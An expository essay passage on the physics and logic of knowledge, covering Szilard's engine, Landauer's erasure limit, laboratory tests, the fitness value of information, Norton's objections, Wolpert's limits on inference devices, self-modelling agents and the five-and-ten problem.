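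Leo Szilard reduced the demon's task to a single molecule in 1929. Norton (2026) describes the engine's cycle in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*. A molecule bounces around a chamber whose walls are at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle, trapping the molecule on one side, and finds out which side. It then attaches a weight to the partition so that the weight rises as the molecule pushes the partition towards the empty side. The molecule gives up energy with each push and gets it back from the walls as heat. When the molecule has the whole chamber to move in again, the demon detaches the weight, puts the partition back where it started and repeats the cycle.

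A one-molecule gas in a volume V has an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. As the volume doubles, the gas does kT ln 2 of work. At 300 K, a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, enough to lift a bacterium by about a third of a micrometre. The demon needs one bit of information to extract this work, because it can't tell which way the partition will move without knowing which side the molecule is on.

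A demon can extract at most kT ln 2 of work on average for each bit of mutual information between its measurement and the molecule's position. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, derive this limit for noisy measurements as a special case of a broader theory.

Suppose the demon relies on a version of the 90% gauge that reports the molecule's side. Letting the gas expand to fill the chamber is now too risky, because one time in ten the partition would be squeezing the molecule into no space at all, which takes unlimited work. The best plan is to stop when the side the gauge favours has 90% of the volume. If the gauge is right, the gas expands from half the chamber to nine-tenths of it and does kT ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.588 kT of work. If the gauge is wrong, the demon has to compress the gas from half the chamber to a tenth, which costs 1.609 kT. The average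 gain is

0.9 × 0.588 kT − 0.1 × 1.609 kT ≈ 0.368 kT

This is 0.531 times kT ln 2, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the demon gets the full value of the gauge's 0.531 bits. The energy comes from the correlation between the gauge's reading and what it measures. If the demon trusted a gauge stuck on "left" in the same way, it would lose 0.511 kT per cycle on average, because the reading would have no such correlation.

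### Resetting the memory

Szilard's engine appears to break the second law by turning heat into work with no other effect. Szilard thought that measuring the molecule's position must create enough entropy to prevent this. The more common explanation today, from Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, is that the demon's record of which side the molecule was on remains after the partition is back in place, so the demon has to erase it to complete the cycle. Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

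*Some Like It Hot* (Jordan and Manikandan, 2019) derives the limit for a memory consisting of a particle in one of N identical wells. The barriers between the wells are normally too high for the particle to cross. To erase the memory, an operator lowers the barriers, so that the particle wanders through all the wells. The operator then pushes it into the leftmost well with a slowly increasing force, raises the barriers again, and removes the force. The particle ends up on the left wherever it started. Once it is free to wander, it resembles a gas that has expanded to N times its volume, and compressing it again takes kT ln N of work (kT ln 2 for two wells), which leaves as heat.

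Shifting the particle straight to the leftmost well would take a different movement for each starting position, so the operator would need another record of where the particle was, and would then have to erase that record.

With a perfect measurement, the demon extracts kT ln 2 of energy from the molecule and uses at least kT ln 2 to clear its memory, so its net gain is at most zero. With the 90% gauge, it extracts only 0.531 kT ln 2. But its memory still contains "left" and "right" equally often, so clearing it in the ordinary way takes the full kT ln 2. The demon therefore loses at least 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle.

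### Engines of cognition

In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (February 2008), Yudkowsky argued from this physics that a mind has to observe a thing to form accurate beliefs about it, and that every rational mind does work in the thermodynamic sense. He reasoned that a mind that could become correlated with molecules without doing work could get net work from Szilard's engine, so a method of getting true beliefs without observation would be a perpetual motion machine.

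Bennett's argument raises a difficulty because it implies that observation can occur without dissipating energy. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, give a simple proof. They start with n unknown bits in the world and a memory of n zeros, and flip each memory bit whose counterpart in the world is 1. If the world's bits are 0110, the memory becomes 0110. Repeating the operation would restore the zeros, so it destroys no information and can in principle release arbitrarily little heat. Yet if the world's bits were fair coin flips, the memory has gained n bits of mutual information with them. The philosopher of physics Bub (2002), in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, agrees that acquiring information need not, in principle, produce entropy, whereas destroying it does.

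If Bennett is right, Yudkowsky's statement is too strong as a claim about a single observation. But even an observation that releases no heat uses up blank memory, which somebody had to prepare. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that when a learner reuses its memory and returns to the same entropy after each cycle, it can acquire at most one bit for every kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 K. A demon with a blank gigabyte could make eight billion perfect one-bit observations before releasing any heat, but resetting its memory would then release at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. A mind with a finite memory that continues to learn must eventually release this heat, so Yudkowsky's claim holds for it over the long run.

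Yudkowsky knew about this argument and considered the choice between measurement and erasure a matter of wording. The total energy dissipated over a complete cycle is indeed the same either way, but the distinction matters for a mind that can delay the dissipation. His other point still holds, because even copying that dissipates no energy requires the memory to interact with the world.

*Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) draws a similar division between using information and storing it. The paper considers a network that computes by physically settling into its lowest-energy state, as connected springs do. If each input has only one such state, changing the input slowly enough takes no net work. Training the network takes at least a few kT of energy per parameter, however slowly it is done.

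These limits are far below the energy that real computers use. Tkachenko estimates that a model with 65 billion parameters uses about one joule to process a token (a word or part of a word), while the Landauer limit for the same calculation on ordinary 16-bit digital hardware is about 10⁻⁸ joules. A physical network running at its fastest useful speed might need only 10⁻¹⁴ joules, though this figure leaves out the energy needed for control, measurement and storing the trained parameters.

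### Laboratory tests

Physicists can now watch and control single particles well enough to build versions of Szilard's engine. In 2010, Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues built one using a microscopic plastic particle tethered to a glass surface in water. Electric fields made turning the particle in one direction like climbing a spiral staircase. Collisions with water molecules jolted it up and down the steps while a camera recorded its position. Whenever a jolt took it up a step, the apparatus changed the fields to block its way back. The particle climbed, gaining more free energy than the work the fields did on it, and the engine converted about 28% of the information from its measurements into free energy.

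Jonne Koski and colleagues built a closer copy of Szilard's engine in 2014. They replaced the molecule with an extra electron in a tiny metal circuit, at about a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. After a detector found where the electron was, they changed the voltage rapidly to trap it there, then slowly returned the voltage to its original value, which let the electron take heat from its surroundings. The engine extracted roughly kT ln 2 of energy for each bit.

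Later engines have used better detectors and faster control. Govind Paneru and colleagues (2018) located a particle in a laser trap to within about a nanometre, and reported that their engine turned nearly all the information available to it into work. In 2021, Tushar Saha and colleagues raised a heavy bead against gravity by moving its trap up after each favourable upward jolt. Heat from the surroundings lifted the bead, just as it lifts the weight in Szilard's engine.

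In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested how much heat is released by erasing one bit. Their memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, held by a laser in one of two neighbouring wells. To erase it, they lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead towards one well and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded movements. Fast erasures released more heat, but as the cycles grew to tens of seconds, the average heat levelled off close to Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. In 2016, Jeongmin Hong and colleagues reset nanoscale magnetic bits, which are much closer to real computer memory, and measured an energy loss that agreed with the limit within two standard deviations.

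These experiments show that the limits describe the particle and its immediate surroundings very well, but not that a complete machine can operate near those limits. The cameras, lasers and computers that ran the experiments used vastly more energy than any of the engines produced, and the heat measurements didn't include that energy.

### The efficiency of repeated readings

An agent usually needs more than one reading. *Entropic Efficiency of Bayesian Inference Protocols* (Shettell and Auffèves, 2026) defines the efficiency of inference as the information gained divided by the minimum energy needed to erase the memory, with both expressed in bits. One reading of the 90% gauge gives 0.531 bits of information and leaves one bit to erase, so its efficiency is about 53%.

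Two readings together give 0.742 bits of information. Erasing them separately takes two bits' worth of energy, which lowers the efficiency to 37%. But the readings usually agree, so their joint entropy is only 1.680 bits, and an erasure procedure that exploits this raises the efficiency to 44%. Shettell and Auffèves show that it makes no difference whether the agent makes its readings at the same time in two memories or one after the other in a single memory, provided the agent can use everything each memory has recorded.

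The two arrangements differ when part of the memory is hidden from the agent. In Shettell and Auffèves's example, three small recorders each copy a bit, and the agent sees only their majority vote. The recorders are noisy before the measurement, and erasure doesn't have to remove this initial noise. If each recorder is right nine times in ten, the vote gives the agent about 0.82 bits of information, and erasure must remove about 0.86 bits of entropy.

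Repeating the measurement with more sets of recorders brings the agent closer to certainty. If it erases all the sets together, correlations between the hidden recorders reduce the energy needed, and the efficiency approaches 100%. If it erases each set before the next measurement, it can use only the earlier votes, so the efficiency levels off at a lower value. If it ignores the correlations, the efficiency falls towards zero, because the energy needed keeps rising while there is at most one bit to learn. More memory can therefore save energy, at least in this idealised account, which counts only entropy and assumes the agent can do its calculations reversibly.

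### Memory that doesn't help prediction

Most things an agent has to track change over time, unlike the coin under the gauge. In *Thermodynamics of Prediction* (2012), Susanne Still, David Sivak and colleagues studied a system at a fixed temperature that is driven by a changing signal. They compared how much the system's state reveals about the current signal with how much it reveals about the signal one step later. The difference is information about the past that doesn't help prediction. They proved that the system must waste, on average, at least kT ln 2 of work for each bit of this information.

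If a sensor's state always matches a two-valued signal that repeats its last value nine times in ten, the sensor has one bit of information about the present value and 0.531 bits about the next. The remaining 0.469 bits are useless for prediction and cause the sensor to dissipate at least 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step. No information would be wasted if the signal never changed, and the whole bit would be wasted if each value were a new coin toss.

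A less accurate sensor can waste less energy. If its state matches the signal nine times in ten, it has 0.531 bits about the present and 0.32 bits about the next value, so 0.211 bits are useless for prediction. Compared with the perfect sensor, its minimum waste is less than half as large, and it has about 40% less predictive information. To operate efficiently, a system should use its limited memory for information that helps predict the future.

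### When actions change the percepts

Still and colleagues assume that the system has no effect on the signal. Fiderer and colleagues study the case where it does, as with any agent whose actions influence what it observes next.

In their model, the agent and its environment pass a small physical system back and forth. It arrives in a state that represents the percept, and the agent changes this to a state that represents its next action. Making a physical system more random can yield work, as the expansion of Szilard's gas does, while making it less random requires work. In units of kT ln 2, the agent's maximum average work per step is therefore

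H(action | memory) − H(percept | memory)

where H is the entropy that remains once the agent's memory is taken into account. The work capacity of an environment is the highest value that any agent can achieve in it. An agent gets more work if it can predict its percepts and if its memory doesn't reveal its actions.

The two aims are compatible if actions don't affect percepts. The agent should then predict as well as its memory allows and choose its actions at random without remembering them. If actions do affect percepts, remembering an action can help predict the next percept, but it also lowers the first term.

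Fiderer and colleagues use an environment with two actions and two percepts to prove that the aims can conflict. Action 0 always produces percept 0, and action 1 produces percept 0 or 1 with equal probability. To predict as well as possible, an agent has to remember which action it took. The first term is then zero and the second can't be negative, so the agent can't extract any work.

An agent with no memory does better. If it chooses its actions with equal probability, the action has an entropy of 1 bit and the percept, which is 1 a quarter of the time, has 0.811 bits. The agent gets the difference, 0.189 units of work per step. It does best by choosing action 0 about 71% of the time, which reduces the action's entropy to 0.8724 bits and the percept's to 0.6009 bits. The work per step is then about 0.272 units, or about 8 × 10⁻²² joules at 300 K. This is the environment's work capacity,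 and memory cannot increase it.

A second example shows that some memory can still be useful. Percept 1 is always followed by percept 0. After percept 0, the agent's action influences the next percept to a degree that Fiderer and colleagues vary from none to complete. With no influence, maximally predictive agents are the most efficient and get a third of a unit per step. With complete influence, they are again among the most efficient. Between these extremes, the best agents found by numerical search remembered enough to predict fairly well but forgot some of their past actions.

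This doesn't contradict Still and colleagues, who proved that useless memory wastes energy, but not that all useful memory is worth the energy it uses. Fiderer and colleagues proved only that in some environments the best predictor isn't the most efficient agent, and the numerical search covered agents with two to four memory states. Their agents' only aim is also to extract work, whereas an animal might spend a few kT to remember where it has just been if this helps it find food.

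### What a cue is worth to a living thing

Information can be worth much more than kT ln 2 per bit to a living thing. *The Fitness Value of Information* (2010), by Matina Donaldson-Matasci, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann, measures the value of a cue about the environment by how much it can increase a lineage's long-run growth. The paper shows that this increase is at most the mutual information between the cue and the environment.

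Suppose each year is wet or dry with equal probability, and a plant's seeds can each grow into a wet-year type or a dry-year type. A plant of the right type leaves four seeds and a plant of the wrong type leaves none. If every seed grew into the same type, the first year of the other kind would wipe out the lineage. Without a cue about the coming year, the best strategy is for half the seeds to grow into each type. The lineage then doubles every year, a growth rate of log₂ 2 = 1 bit per generation.

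Now suppose that a spring temperature shared by all the plants predicts the year correctly nine times in ten, like the 90% gauge. The best strategy is for 90% of the seeds to follow the cue and 10% to do the opposite. The lineage multiplies by 3.6 when the cue is right and by 0.4 when it is wrong, so its long-run growth rate is

0.9 × log₂ 3.6 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 1.531 bits per generation

The increase is 0.531 bits, exactly the information the cue carries. On average, the lineage now multiplies by about 2.9 a year instead of 2. Szilard's demon stops the partition at 90% of the volume, and the seeds hedge in the same proportions. The proportions match because the demon's work depends on the logarithm of the change in volume, and the lineage's long-run growth depends on the logarithm of each year's multiplication.

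The increase is often smaller than the limit. If plants of the wrong type left two seeds instead of none, the lineage would grow by 1.585 bits per generation without the cue and 1.9 with it. The cue's 0.531 bits of information would then add only 0.315 bits of growth per generation.

The limit also depends on the whole lineage receiving the same cue. If every seed had its own independent 90% gauge, nine-tenths of a large population would choose correctly each year. The growth rate would be log₂ 3.6 ≈ 1.848 bits, an increase of 0.848 bits. This increase is more than the information any single gauge carries, but less than the full bit that many independent gauges carry together.

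The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by swimming straight for about a second, tumbling to a random new direction and swimming again. If the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, it delays the next tumble. In *Escherichia coli chemotaxis is information limited* (2021), Henry Mattingly, Keita Kamino and colleagues derived a limit on how fast a cell can climb a chemical gradient given the rate at which it receives information. They then measured the speed of swimming cells and the signals inside individual cells.

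In shallow gradients, the cells received information at a rate on the order of 0.01 bits per second. A cell would therefore need more than a minute to collect the one bit it needs to tell whether it is swimming up or down the gradient, but it must decide whether to tumble about once a second. The cells still used the information well, climbing at speeds within a factor of two of the theoretical limit.

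By Landauer's limit, 0.01 bits per second requires only about 3 × 10⁻²³ watts, a negligible part of a bacterium's energy use. In a later study, the same group calculated that an ideal sensor that counted every arriving molecule would get about a hundred times as much information as the cells do, so the number of arriving molecules doesn't explain the low rate either. The actual cause is still unknown.

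### Norton's objection

*Going Round in Circles* (2014) describes an apparent consensus among physicists that information processing and thermodynamics are connected. Norton has opposed this view for decades. Norton (2005) considered Landauer's principle too vague and too weakly supported to explain why Maxwell's demon must fail. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), he argues that the field has never had a sound foundation.

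One of Norton's arguments, developed with John Earman in 1998, is a dilemma. If physicists assume that the second law applies to the demon, then the demon can't break it, and information only helps them work out where the entropy goes. If they don't assume it, they need an independent reason to believe that using information produces entropy, and Norton thinks nobody has given one. He also points to demons that don't seem to collect any information, such as a spring-loaded trapdoor that only fast molecules can push open. Liouville's theorem, a result in mechanics about the number of possible microscopic states, rules out all such devices.

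According to Norton, Bennett accepted in 2003 that Landauer's principle follows from the second law, but replied that it is still useful for teaching students that information processing does not inherently require about kT of energy per step. In this modest defence, Bennett concedes that information isn't a new ingredient of physics. But the limits on what a demon can gain from a noisy measurement still hold, even though they follow from older principles. The results about plants and bacteria are also unaffected, since they concern growth and swimming speed, not thermodynamic entropy.

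Norton next argues that the formulas for entropy in thermodynamics and information theory look alike but use different kinds of probability. A molecule free to roam a chamber spends half its time on each side, so its probabilities describe what it does. A molecule that stores a bit must stay on one side, so a probability of one-half describes only someone's ignorance about which side it is on. Norton concludes that a memory full of unknown data has no more thermodynamic entropy than a blank one. The entropy that erasure creates comes from lowering the barrier and letting the molecule roam, which is Jordan and Manikandan's first step.

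Sources disagree about whether the energy needed to erase a bit depends on what is known about it. If a bit is known to be 0 nine times in ten, its information entropy is 0.469 bits, so Landauer's principle suggests that erasing it could take as little as 0.325 kT. Norton says that every procedure in the literature requires kT ln 2 ≈ 0.693 kT, whatever the probabilities are. Yet Shettell and Auffèves rely on "smart" erasure, in which the energy required depends on what the agent knows.

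A simple version of smart erasure starts by raising the energy of the less likely well by kT ln 9 while the barrier is still up. This takes work only when the particle is in that well, so the average work is 0.1 × 2.197 kT ≈ 0.220 kT. A free particle would now spend nine-tenths of its time in the other well, so lowering the barrier doesn't change the probabilities. Confining the particle to that other well takes another 0.105 kT, for a total of 0.325 kT. So a procedure that takes less work exists in theory, but the calculation assumes that every step can be both slow and reliable, which Norton denies.

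He considers that denial his most important argument. Heat jiggles everything at the molecular scale, including the partition, the weight and whatever moves them, and this can undo any step that is close to balance. Making a step W times as likely to finish as to slip back to its starting point creates k ln W of entropy. Odds of only 20 to 1 require about 3k, which at 300 K corresponds to about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. That is more than four times the energy Szilard's engine gains in a whole cycle, and each cycle has many steps.

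Jordan and Manikandan reply that Landauer's principle is only a lower limit and that real erasure usually wastes much more energy. They add that external work can compress the particle's states without depending on lucky fluctuations, and they also cite the experiments. Norton answers that the field doing the compressing and the circuits that control it fluctuate too. In 2024 the philosopher Wayne Myrvold published a proof of Landauer's principle that was meant to account for fluctuations, but Norton cites it as a recent example of neglecting them.

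Bérut's bead released heat close to kT ln 2, as Landauer's principle predicts, but the large laser controlling it dissipated enough energy to make its own fluctuations unimportant. Norton's claim is about the total dissipation, including the laser's, so the experiment doesn't settle whether he is right. Refuting him would require a complete device, including its controls, that erased bits reliably while dissipating less energy than his formula allows.

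If Norton is right, a memory can't reliably copy even one bit without creating entropy, so the entropy-free observations Bennett describes are impossible too. Yudkowsky would then be right that a mind has to create entropy to become correlated with anything, both when it observes and when it clears its memory. But the amount would depend on the number of steps and how reliable they had to be, and it would be the same for a process that carried no information.

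## What a reasoner inside the world cannot know

Even an agent with unlimited energy and memory could not know everything about a world that contains it. David Wolpert has proved limits of this kind for what he calls inference devices, a class that includes anything that answers questions about the world by observing, predicting or remembering.

### Questions and answers as physical facts

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts with a scientist who sets up an instrument before noon, reads it after noon and answers a question about the temperature at noon, such as "Was it 20°C?" Like the astronaut with the lunar rock, she must be able to answer every question of this form correctly. A record she can't interpret doesn't count as an observation. If a camera films a falling tree but encrypts the film in a way she can't undo, she doesn't observe the fall by watching the film.

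Prediction has the same structure with the times in a different order. At nine o'clock a forecaster considers the question "Will it be cloudy at noon?", and at eleven he answers it. With memory, the question comes after the event. Wolpert shows that devices that control something also fit the pattern.

The scientist and her instrument are part of the universe, so the question she asks and the answer she gives are facts about its history, just as the temperature is. Let u stand for one complete possible history of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions of u. X(u) is the question, together with everything else about how the device is set up, and Y(u) is the answer, which is either yes or no. The variable that the device is asked about is a third function, Γ(u). The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is some set-up x such that

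in every history where X(u) = x, Y(u) is yes if Γ(u) = γ and no otherwise.

Wolpert illustrates this with a universe that has three possible histories. Suppose the variable is whether the sky is clear or cloudy. In the first history, the device has set-up 1, the sky is clear and the answer is yes. In the second, it has set-up 2, the sky is clear and the answer is no. In the third, it has set-up 1, the sky is cloudy and the answer is no. Set-up 1 always gives the right answer to "Is it clear?", and set-up 2 always gives the right answer to "Is it cloudy?", so the device infers the state of the sky.

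The device gets credit for the second question even though set-up 2 occurs only under a clear sky. Wolpert acknowledges that his definition counts answers that are right by accident. This makes his negative results stronger, because a device that fails this lenient test would also fail a stricter version.

### Laplace's demon

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, that could calculate the entire past and future from knowledge of every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment. Wolpert's first theorem states that for every inference device there is some variable that it can't infer. One such variable is the device's own answer. To infer it, the device would need a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer no?" But answering yes would be wrong because its answer would not be no, and answering no would be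 wrong because its answer would be no.

A computer can be unable to answer a question correctly even when the question doesn't mention the computer. Suppose a computer has until eleven o'clock to answer a question about the state of the universe at noon. Some of the states the universe could be in at eleven have "yes" on the computer's display. The laws of physics lead from these to a set of noon states, H. The question is, "Will the universe be outside H at noon?" If the computer displays "yes" at eleven, the universe will be in H at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it displays "no", the universe will be outside H, so that answer is also wrong, provided that the laws never lead two different states to the same one.

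Giving the computer more time or the correct answer doesn't help. If it was going to display "no", the correct answer was "yes", but if somebody makes it display "yes" instead, the correct answer becomes "no".

The theorem also applies to answers given after the event. A computer that answers in the afternoon can be asked whether the universe at noon was in a state that would lead it to answer no. So an infallible all-purpose observer or recorder is as impossible as an infallible all-purpose predictor. Laplace could not escape the theorem by building a second demon to answer the questions that defeat the first, a third to help the second, and an overseer to choose between them, because the whole team would count as one device.

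### Two devices that study each other

Wolpert's second theorem is about two devices, called Bob and Alice in one of his examples, that each have to answer questions about the other's answer. To infer Alice's answer, Bob needs one set-up that guarantees his answer matches hers, so that he can answer "Is Alice saying yes?", and another that guarantees it differs, so that he can answer "Is Alice saying no?"

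If Bob can do this, the two answers compare as follows:

| | Alice's first set-up | Alice's second set-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's first set-up** | same | same |
| **Bob's second set-up** | different | different |

To infer Bob's answer, Alice would need one column that is entirely "same" and another that is entirely "different". But both of her columns contain one of each, so she can't be sure of the right answer to either question about Bob. More set-ups wouldn't help, because a row that is entirely "same" crosses every column and leaves none that can be entirely "different".

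The argument requires that every combination of the devices' set-ups be possible, in which case Wolpert calls the devices distinguishable. If a referee always gave Bob and Alice matching instructions, telling both to give the same answer or both to give different ones, the conflicting combinations would never arise and each could infer the other. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest.

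Strong inference is a stricter relation, Wolpert's counterpart to one computer emulating another. The first device must be able to force the second into any of its set-ups and correctly answer questions about the second's conclusion. Wolpert proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their set-ups are linked. For each set-up of the second device, the first needs at least two different set-ups that force the second into it, one for each question about the second's answer. If the second device also strongly inferred the first, some set-up of the second would force the first into a single set-up. The first device's two different set-ups would then have to be the same, which is impossible.

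Wolpert summarises this result by saying that a universe can contain at most one strong inference device. This is true if "strong inference device" means one that strongly infers all the others. The theorem still allows a hierarchy in which one device strongly infers a second, which strongly infers a third.

### When the answers only have to be probably right

Wolpert also considers devices that make mistakes. His measure of accuracy takes the best set-up for each question and averages the results, on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss. Suppose Bob and Alice each have two set-ups, which are equally likely and statistically independent of the other's. Then

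Bob's accuracy × Alice's accuracy ≤ 1/4.

Alice and Bob can both have an accuracy of 1/2 if each answers one of two questions about the other perfectly and guesses at random on the second. If Bob is right 90% of the time, his accuracy is 0.8, and the bound limits Alice's accuracy to about 0.31, so she can be right at most about 66% of the time.

Wolpert points out that his result resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which also puts a limit on a product of uncertainties. But his theory has no measure of distance or time, so he can't state a true counterpart to Heisenberg's principle.

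The bound depends on statistical independence. If every combination of set-ups only has to be possible, Bob and Alice can both have an accuracy arbitrarily close to 1, because the combinations that force an error might almost never occur. Wolpert describes his second theorem as "barely true" in this case. It still rules out two infallible devices, but it allows two that rarely err.

### How much the theorems rule out

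The only physical assumption in Wolpert's theorems is that the device and its answers are part of the world. The theorems would hold in a finite universe without quantum mechanics or chaos, where tiny differences never grow into large ones. They would also hold for a machine that could send signals faster than light or solve problems no ordinary computer can. They apply to agents of every size, unlike the limit Lewandowski and colleagues proved for patches of cells.

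This generality has a drawback, because the variable that defeats a device is built from the device's own answer. Wolpert writes that his limits are often irrelevant in practice, since people usually want to know about a particular set of variables, not every possible one. For example, a weather computer that can't predict its own display might still predict the weather perfectly.

Wolpert proves that if the universe has a countable number of possible histories, then for any variable with at least three values, some device infers it. A device here is any suitable pair of functions, so it may be impossible to build. A fact that one device cannot infer can also be obvious to others. Anyone standing next to the computer can read its answer from the display, and the computer could report that answer correctly a minute later, though its later answer would raise the same problem.

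The theorems don't rule out people predicting their own behaviour either. Wolpert says that control engineering refutes an earlier claim that a prediction about someone's future can't take into account the effect of their learning it. A man who says he will catch the five o'clock train has taken into account that saying so makes him more likely to catch it.

Wolpert's variable seems less contrived when somebody reacts to the answer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. The road then depends on the map as Wolpert's variable depends on the device's answer, so no map can be correct. Two rock-paper-scissors players who both want to win and can predict each other better than chance have a similar problem.

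Wolpert's original standard also requires a guarantee that the inference is correct. The 90% gauge doesn't infer the coin's state, because no setup guarantees a correct reading. By this standard real instruments infer almost nothing, even without trick questions, although many provide excellent evidence. An agent that only needs to be right most of the time can usually ignore the first two theorems, and needs to consider the bound on accuracy only when it and another agent are trying to predict each other.

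### Can an agent contain a model of itself?

A separate argument about self-knowledge concerns size. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A complete model of an agent's world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would take up all the room the agent has.

An agent with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. If it uses six of those bits to describe itself, it has only 64 possible descriptions, so each must cover 16 states on average. If it uses all ten bits, the description is the memory itself, and no bits are left to describe the rest of the world.

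Self-reproducing programs, known as quines, show that an agent can nevertheless contain a complete description of its own code. Consider this instruction:

Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes the whole instruction again, including the quoted part. The instruction quotes only half of its own text but gives the steps for reconstructing the other half. A computer program can use the same trick to obtain a full copy of its code and then reason about that copy.

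A description can also be much shorter than the thing it describes. Two programs can behave identically even if one is a thousand times longer than the other. An agent that runs the long program could hold an exact model of its world that represents the agent with the short program. So being part of the world doesn't by itself rule out an exact model of it.

These replies work for an agent's code and for the laws that govern its world, but not for its complete physical state at a given moment. A quine reproduces a fixed text, whereas an agent's memory changes as it thinks, including the part that stores the self-model. If all 1,024 states of the ten-bit agent can occur, six bits cannot distinguish all of them under any description.

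An agent can have an exact description and still not know what follows from it. An agent that tried to predict its next thought by simulating itself in full would have to simulate the simulation as well, and so on without end. It can avoid this by finding a shortcut, such as a proof that it will behave in a certain way, but one may not exist.

### Measuring one's own state

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system develops.

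An observer inside the system it measures has to record the result in itself, and it is only part of that system. According to *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, if two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer can't tell them apart. For example, suppose an observer consists of three switches in a sealed room with five other switches. The room has 256 possible states but the observer has only eight, so each state of the observer is compatible with 32 states of the room. A second observer outside the room, with eight switches of its own, could record the state of every switch inside.

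Breuer also derives a consequence for quantum mechanics. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen drew attention to the strong correlations that quantum theory predicts between separated particles. Breuer's theorem implies that observers can't measure correlations of this kind between themselves and something outside them.

*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion with an argument closer to Wolpert's. Aerts treats an observation as an interaction that leaves the observer in a state indicating yes or no, and calls it perfect only if the answer would be right whatever state the observed thing was in. Without this requirement, an observer stuck on "yes" would count as perfect about half the time, like the gauge stuck on "heads". Aerts shows that an observer always has some properties it can't observe perfectly.

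The proof is a diagonal argument, which applies each possible observer state to itself. In outline, it uses the property of being in a state in which an observer would answer no if it observed itself. An observer that could detect this property perfectly would have to be in some state while doing so. If it answers no when it observes itself in that state, then it has the property and should have answered yes. If it answers yes, then it doesn't have the property and should have answered no.

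Neither theorem prevents people from learning most of what they want to know about themselves. A man with a thermometer can find out whether he has a fever, even though his atoms could be arranged in an enormous number of ways at each temperature. Breuer proved that an observer inside a system cannot detect some differences between its states, but not that those differences matter to the observer.

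### The five-and-ten problem

Too much self-knowledge can also cause trouble for an agent. If Emmy is certain that she won't take the five-dollar bill, she can't calculate what taking it would be worth. An agent that chooses between five and ten dollars by logical proof instead of probability can even prove that taking the ten would be worse.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent that knows its own code and the code of its world. The agent gets five dollars if it takes the five and ten dollars if it takes the ten. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

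One would expect it to take the ten, since no sensible proof could say that the five is worth more. But consider the statement P:

If the agent takes the five it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing.

Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five because five is more than zero. The agent then gets five dollars, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in standard logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true.

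The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, states that whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can also prove the statement itself. So there is a proof of P, and with enough time the agent finds it and takes the five. The agent has made no logical error, and thinking for longer wouldn't help. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof a "spurious proof".

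The example is slightly contrived, as they acknowledge, because the agent takes the ten only by default. A fairer example would use an agent that looks for any proof about what the two actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever action is better according to that proof. In this simple world the correct proof is very short, so the agent takes the ten. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. In a more complicated world, where the correct proof is longer, the agent may find a spurious one first.

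The agent can't be sure that its hardware will follow its code, but this uncertainty doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is 95% confident it is in this situation can still have the same problem within that 95%. Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. Suppose an agent always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It might then reason that going right would be a disaster, because it would be insane if it did so. Its expectation about the right path is well defined, but it gives no information about what is actually there.

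An agent could instead occasionally take each action at random, in a way it can't predict, and learn from the results. This usually works, but an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's code and would reject an agent that steals as a policy, but might overlook a theft committed once as a random experiment. The agent could learn from such an experiment that stealing is profitable, although a policy of stealing would keep it from getting the job.

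One might also change the logic. The spurious proof relies on the rule that a false condition makes any "if" statement true, and some logicians have developed systems without that rule. But the new system would also have to support the rest of the agent's reasoning.

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of what it means for an agent that is part of the world to consider an action it won't take. They aren't predicting that real machines will leave ten-dollar bills on the table. The problem looks easy to people because they see it from outside and can imagine putting a different agent into it. People also take the ten when they are the ones choosing. A woman who knows she will take the ten may think she would have to be blind to take the five, which is a strange prediction, but it doesn't stop her from taking the ten.

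### Uncertainty about what follows

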